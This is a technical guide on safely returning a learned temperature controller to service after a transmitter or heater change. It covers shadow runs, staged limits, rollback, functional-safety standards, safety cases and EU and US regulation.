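The tank passes this test even with the damping left at 60 seconds, but the runtime filter fails if it receives that damped signal. Suppose the simulated policy always commands as much heat as the filter allows, and disturbances add half a degree every minute. Starting at the setpoint, the tank reaches about 5.25 degrees, above the limit the filter is supposed to enforce, because the reading lags behind the rising temperature. Tests with a healthy policy wouldn't reveal this, so engineers also need to simulate a faulty one.

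### Step 5: Run the policy in shadow

In shadow operation, a copy of the policy receives live readings from the new transmitter, but its commands don't reach the heater. In Sha and colleagues' upgrade procedure, new software first runs this way while engineers monitor its output, and it takes over only after that output has settled.

For the tank, the shadow run could last a week and include at least one startup and several setpoint changes. The limits on command differences from step 4 still apply. The software should also handle every missing or frozen reading without sending an invalid command.

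Engineers can also compare the policy with the fallback. Sha and colleagues observe that different controllers tend to agree more when the plant is far from its setpoint, because any reasonable controller pushes it back. When the tank's temperature is more than one degree from its setpoint, the policy's command and the fallback's should at least have the same sign.

A controller with memory can accumulate error while it runs as a shadow copy. Suppose the policy has the integral term from earlier, −2 times the running sum of past readings, and the tank stays 0.1 degrees too warm for an hour under the live controller. The shadow copy keeps adding up an error it can't correct, and after an hour its command is 12 units too low. Before it takes over, engineers should set its memory so that its command matches the live one. If the policy uses its previous command as an input, the shadow copy needs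 the command that the heater actually received.

A successful shadow run still doesn't show that the loop will be stable, because the live controller is the one keeping the temperature steady.

### Step 6: Hand over without a jump

The fallback first runs the tank for an hour using the old transmitter, which confirms that the fallback works before anyone has to rely on it. The policy then takes over with the corrected signal from the new transmitter.

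For the same reading, the policy's command is twice the fallback's. Switching when the tank is one degree too warm would therefore change the command by 4 units. If operators wait until the deviation is below 0.2 degrees, the change is at most 0.8 units. Software can remove this jump by adding the difference to the policy's first command as an offset, then reducing the offset to zero over the next few minutes.

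During this stage, the policy can add or remove only 5 units of heat. That is just enough to offset a draught that cools the tank by half a degree a minute, which takes 4.4 units. If the policy fails and commands maximum heating, the tank takes about five minutes to get 2 degrees too warm, whereas it would take one minute with the usual limit of 20 units.

The fallback takes over if the old transmitter, corrected by 0.6 degrees, shows a deviation of more than 2 degrees, or if the two corrected readings differ by more than 0.3 degrees for five minutes. In the cooling plants, control returned automatically to the old system if the learned controller exceeded a constraint by too much. Staff from the developers or the building-controls company could also withdraw the learned controller if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

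A common mistake is to move the fallback controller to the new transmitter at the same time as the learned controller, because a fault in that transmitter would then affect both. Another is to hand over control just before a night shift or a holiday, when the engineers who know the change are away.

### Step 7: Widen the limits

Sha and colleagues designed Simplex so that engineers could start a new component with extra safety checks and relax them as the risk fell. The table applies this idea to the tank.

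| Limit on the policy's command | Minimum experience | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | One shift with an engineer present | No withdrawals, and the transmitters agree within 0.3 degrees |
| 10 units | Three days and five setpoint changes | Spread of the temperature no more than 10 percent above its old value |
| 20 units | Four weeks and 30 setpoint changes or upsets | No unexplained withdrawals or filter interventions |

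The number of events often matters more than the number of days. About 200 independent readings, a little over three hours of data, are enough to detect a 10 percent increase in the temperature's spread at two standard errors. But three hours without a large upset provide little evidence of how the policy would handle one. Even after 30 upsets without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten (at 95 percent confidence).

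Engineers should set these conditions before the handover. If they choose them afterwards, production pressure may lead them to excuse a bad result. After any unexplained withdrawal, the policy goes back to the 5-unit limit until someone finds the cause.

### Step 8: Record the version and the way back

Besides the policy's parameters, the version record for the tank has to include the transmitter's model, range and damping, the 0.6-degree correction, the normalization constants, the filter's equation and the current command limits. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller whose plant model updates at regular intervals and whose objective operators can change while it runs. The record for such a system also needs the date of each model update and the objective in force at the time.

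Rollback means restoring a combination of equipment and software that worked before. Restoring only the old software would remove the 0.6-degree correction while leaving the new transmitter in place, and the tank would run about half a degree cooler. If the old transmitter is no longer available, engineers need a tested version of the old policy that works with the new transmitter.

Staff should rehearse the rollback before widening the limits. For this tank, the fallback should take over within one minute, and staff should be able to restore the previous combination within one shift. Sha and colleagues keep the old software until the switch succeeds, so that the system can return to it automatically.

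According to the guidance attached to the US rule, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a time limit. The tightened command limits and the 0.6-degree correction both need an expiry date. Before that date, engineers should either approve them as permanent or remove them through another review.

The old transmitter can stay in place as an independent check if it is still reliable. Removing it would require moving the filter and the fallback to another sensor, a separate change that needs its own tests.

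### If the heater changes instead

Engineers usually can't run a new heater alongside the old one. Replay is also less useful, because the records show how the tank responded to the old heater. A shadow run can show that the policy receives valid readings, but not whether its gain suits the new heater.

The fallback therefore runs the tank first, with small commands, while engineers measure the heater's strength, b. If the new heater is 2.5 times as strong, an extra 5 units should warm the tank by 1.25 degrees in a minute instead of 0.5. With random disturbances of 0.1 degrees, one test estimates b with a standard error of 0.02, and ten tests reduce that to about 0.006.

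Engineers should update the runtime filter before the policy returns. With the stronger heater, its condition becomes

u ≤ 8 − 1.6x

At the setpoint, the filter now allows at most 8 units of extra heat instead of 20. The policy also needs retraining, because u = −8y is unstable with this heater. According to Lademann and colleagues, retraining generally includes a new search for training settings. The retrained policy then goes through simulation, shadow operation and the staged handover as before.

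## Standards, law and the safety case for critical plants

Engineers who return a learned controller to service often have to justify the decision to an assessor, who may work for a regulator, an insurer, a certification company or another department of the same firm. The assessor can insist that they comply with any law that covers the plant, and with a standard if a law, permit or contract refers to it, which is often the case. Engineers don't have to follow guidance papers, but they should expect to explain why if they ignore one.

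### Functional safety and the ordinary control system

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both deal with safety functions, each of which brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazard. The example tank has one safety function, in which its safety instrumented system cuts the heater's power when the temperature reaches 8 degrees above the setpoint.

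A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable a safety function has to be. The standards use one scale for functions that act at most once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failure rate (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
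| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

Engineers work backwards from the risk they can tolerate. Suppose they accept the tank overheating dangerously once in 2,000 years, and the control system lets it reach 8 degrees once in ten years. The heater trip can then fail at most one in every 200 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2.

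A learned controller is usually part of the plant's ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, unless engineers build that system to the safety standard, they can't assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it reduces any risk by more than a factor of ten. The same limits apply to PID loops. A neural policy therefore can't replace the heater trip, however well it performs.

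These limits are upper bounds, and a new policy won't necessarily reach them. If the tank's policy fails once in 10,000 hours, the trip has to act almost once a year. The same SIL 2 trip then allows a dangerous overheating about once in 230 years instead of once in 2,000.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

The main document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it.

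TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify AI by how close it is to a safety function. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at Level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At Level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, it is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

The tank's policy seems to belong at Level C, even though the heater trip has its own sensor and logic. A policy that overheats the tank more often makes the trip act more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in how often a safety system has to act as its example of Level C. At that level, learning has to stop before the controller enters service; only Level D allows learning during operation. On this reading, a temperature controller that never stops learning, which some researchers recommend, doesn't fit the classification. The classification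 is only an example, though, so an assessor can use it to question a design but can't reject the design for breaking a rule.

The passages on drift in TR 5469 are the most relevant to changes after deployment. One cause of drift they list is replacing a sensor with a variant that has a different bias voltage. TR 5469 suggests looking for such causes in the risk analysis and assessing update procedures from the earliest stages of design. Engineers also need to know when it is safe to install an update and how to tell if one has failed.

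It also gives a reason to be careful with retraining. Engineers can usually verify each protective measure separately in conventional software, but training data added to reduce one risk may change how a neural network handles another. A policy retrained for a stronger heater therefore has to pass the old tests for missing and frozen readings again.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain actual requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Assessors can take questions from a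 draft, but they can't demand compliance with it.

### What a failure-free record can prove

One might hope to settle the matter by running the controller until its record is good enough. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance has to be at most 5 percent, so

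T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ

For a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, T is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs, T rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. This rate is only the boundary of SIL 1 on the continuous scale, and reaching SIL 2 would take 340 failure-free years.

The controller on ENEOS Materials' distillation column has one of the longest public records, with more than four years in service. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time and nobody changed the policy, those 35,000 hours would only show that the dangerous failure rate is below about 1 in 12,000 hours. Its 35-day trial alone couldn't rule out a dangerous failure every 12 days.

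If plants pooled their hours, thirty-four tanks would need only a year, provided they had the same policy, the same kind of sensor and similar operating conditions. A simulator can run 300,000 hours of this tank quickly, since that is only 18 million one-minute steps, but the result is the failure rate of the simulated tank. If the simulator omits the new transmitter's 60-second filter, running it for longer will not reveal the filter's effect.

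After any change, engineers have to decide how much of the old record still counts. TR 5469 warns that such statistics depend on test data being similar enough to conditions in service, and a new transmitter puts that similarity in doubt. Sometimes engineers can still claim part of the record. If they can show that the change at most doubles the failure rate, each old hour counts as at least half an hour. If the rate could be ten times as high, each old hour counts as six minutes. Engineers have to argue for the factor of two or ten from what they know about the change, because the old record can't supply it.

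### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, is a prominent method for machine learning. It provides argument templates in six stages. Engineers define the safety claim and operating conditions, turn them into requirements for the learned component, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and test it inside the whole system.

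*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The main change is in the data stage, because an RL policy generates its own data by acting. Engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of using fixed datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see.

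The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal at least 60 percent of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions. The policy passed the developers' 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal in 57.6 percent of them and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage.

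The hidden verification plan served its purpose, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The developers' success rate was 60.2 percent, and with 1,000 trials chance could easily account for three percentage points either way, so they hadn't shown that the true rate was above 60. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests report an average, which can be within the limit even when many missions exceed 20 steps. The formal version of the requirements also swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but an assessor has to catch such errors because a proof based on the wrong requirement doesn't show that the system meets the intended one.

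In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to switch heaters in a simulated submarine cooling loop after the loss of a pump. Training included errors of 1 kelvin in the temperature readings, chosen to hinder the policy. In tests with errors of 4 kelvin, the policy still kept the temperature below its limit after an initial transient. A safety case could also cite this result as evidence of how much sensor error the controller tolerates, at least in the simulator.

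They also trained a decision tree to imitate the policy using rules that people could read. The best tree matched up to 97 percent of the policy's actions. It used only two of the seven inputs, so it can't run the plant, and proving something about the tree wouldn't prove it about the policy. But it did reveal that the policy, strangely, turns on all the heaters when one side of the loop is much hotter than the other.

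Montana and colleagues consider this arguably harmless, because the physics of the loop prevents such large differences. This is true of the actual temperatures, but a faulty thermometer could still report such a difference. If one read far too low, the policy might turn on full heat while the loop was already hot. The safety case should therefore state that the behaviour is acceptable only while both thermometers work, and that part of the argument should be reviewed again after any sensor change.

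### An argument for the new transmitter

Under AMLAS and its RL version, developers return to an earlier stage when evidence gathered during development doesn't support a safety claim. Engineers can handle changes in service the same way by listing, next to each claim, the changes that would require them to reassess it.

For the tank's new transmitter, the top claim could be that the heater trip will still be needed at most once in ten years. The stated conditions would include a heater no stronger than the original, disturbances of at most half a degree a minute, commands of at most 20 units in either direction, and a transmitter damping of 5 seconds.

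| Claim | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy receives the same readings as before | Comparison of both transmitters at three temperatures | Any change of transmitter, range, damping, scaling or probe position |
| The policy controls the tank with those readings | Closed-loop simulation, shadow run and staged handover | Retraining, a different heater, or later readings |
| If the policy commands too much heat, the runtime filter keeps the tank below 8 degrees | Calculation, and calibration of the old transmitter | Moving the filter to the new transmitter, a stronger heater, or larger disturbances |
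| If the filter also fails, the trip cuts the power | SIL 2 assessment and regular tests of the trip | A new trip sensor or limit, or more frequent trips |

The third claim needs no statistics about the neural network. The filter limits the command to at most 20 − 4x, where x is the measured deviation from the setpoint. If the old transmitter, which supplies that measurement, reads e degrees low, even a policy that always commands maximum heat can't take the tank beyond 5 + 0.8e degrees above the setpoint. The tank reaches 8 degrees above the setpoint only if the transmitter reads more than 3.75 degrees low. Much of the argument now depends on the failure rate of a thermometer, and plants have decades of records on thermometers.

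The filter also makes the policy's own target easier to meet. If the filter runs on separate hardware, engineers can claim the full factor of ten that IEC 61511 allows. The policy may then command dangerous heating once a year without the trip acting more than once in ten years. Showing a rate below once a year takes three failure-free years. If the policy ran for five years on the old transmitter without a dangerous failure, and engineers can justify the factor of two, those years count as two and a half. Another half year without a dangerous failure would complete the evidence.

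Until then, they could keep the policy's commands within 5 units, so that the trip would act only if something else also added more than 0.3 degrees a minute.

The weak point is the assumption that the policy and the filter fail independently. If deposits coat both thermometers, or the filter runs on the same processor as the policy, the factor of ten no longer applies, and the argument again requires about thirty failure-free years. An assessor with limited time should probably check this assumption first.

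### What the law requires

The US process safety rule on reviewing changes is already binding. The European rules are more specific about AI, but most of them don't apply yet.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms. It mainly covers equipment with powered moving parts, so the heated tank is outside that definition unless it has something like a motor-driven stirrer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review includes critical infrastructure in the first group. For critical infrastructure, the rules cover safety components, for example in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

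Machinery no longer falls in the second group. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

The same amendment narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation don't qualify, even inside a product that safety law regulates. A supplier that sells a controller to save steam could therefore be outside the high-risk rules. The policy may still decide how often the heater trip has to act, so engineers shouldn't take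 the legal category as a measure of the risk. (Recitals explain a law, and the binding definition is in its articles.)

Both EU laws define "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. Under the AI Act, it is a change outside the provider's original assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. On equipment these laws cover, a transmitter swap like the tank's would normally not qualify, because it adds no hazard. A heater 2.5 times as strong might qualify if it forced engineers to redesign the trip.

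The Machinery Regulation is strictest about safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, which an independent body must assess. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of these systems as central to the regulation. The category clearly includes a safety component that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it includes one that learned only before delivery.

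### Advice from agencies, and what companies report

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from Australia and several other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, check that it is justified for the task, test and govern it, keep it under human oversight, and make sure it can fail safely. Their advice does not set a failure rate or test that a controller must meet.

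The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It too sets out principles and leaves each country's licensing rules unchanged. Broadly, it links the scrutiny an AI system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how much it can do without human involvement. Under this approach, a controller that moves valves in a reactor's cooling system would need far more evidence than software that suggests maintenance dates.

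Fadhili and ENEOS Materials have kept conventional safeguards around their learned controllers, which is broadly consistent with this advice. But companies mainly publicize savings in energy and labour, which don't show how often dangerous failures occur or which changes would require the controller to be approved again.

### Approving one version or a range of updates

The usual practice is to approve one fixed version of the controller. For the tank, that means u = −8y with a particular transmitter and heater. This keeps the controller reproducible, but every improvement needs a new approval. If approval takes months, the plant may keep running a policy that no longer suits it.

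The alternative is to approve a range of updates in advance, together with the tests that each update must pass. The AI Act leaves room for this. When a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose something similar for robots that keep learning, and compare it with the change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. Their paper is a company's draft framework and includes no trial, so it doesn't show that the design works.

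For the tank, an assessor might approve any gain from 5 to 9, as long as the measured heater strength stays between 0.08 and 0.13 and readings arrive promptly. Every combination in those ranges gives a pole between −0.27 and 0.5, so the loop is stable and responds fairly quickly. If the heater became 30 percent stronger, engineers could lower the gain from 8 to the new best value of 6.43 without another approval. A heater 2.5 times as strong would be outside the approved range, so they would need a new approval.

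A range of software updates is valid only for a stated range of sensors and machinery. The condition that readings arrive promptly is essential but easy to omit. If a new transmitter delays each reading by a minute, the highest approved gain with the strongest approved heater gives a modulus of 1.08, and the loop is unstable.

Engineers also have to measure each update against the original approval. If the rule instead allowed any gain within 10 percent of the previous version, ten increases in a row could take the gain from 8 to 20.7, past the limit of 19 where the tank becomes unstable. Eide and Holt avoid this by measuring distance from a fixed, certified region. They also treat a changed environment differently from a changed controller. If the plant has moved outside the conditions of the certificate, restricting the controller isn't enough, and the certificate needs revision.

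The range of changes to approve in advance is much harder to define for a large neural policy. The assessor would have to limit the policy's behaviour instead of its weights, for example by capping how far its command may change per degree of temperature. That limit is easy to check with one input, but with fifty inputs, trying ten values of each in every combination would take 10⁵⁰ tests. Approval in advance is therefore most practical when the part that learns is small, such as a PID gain, a setpoint or a sensor correction.
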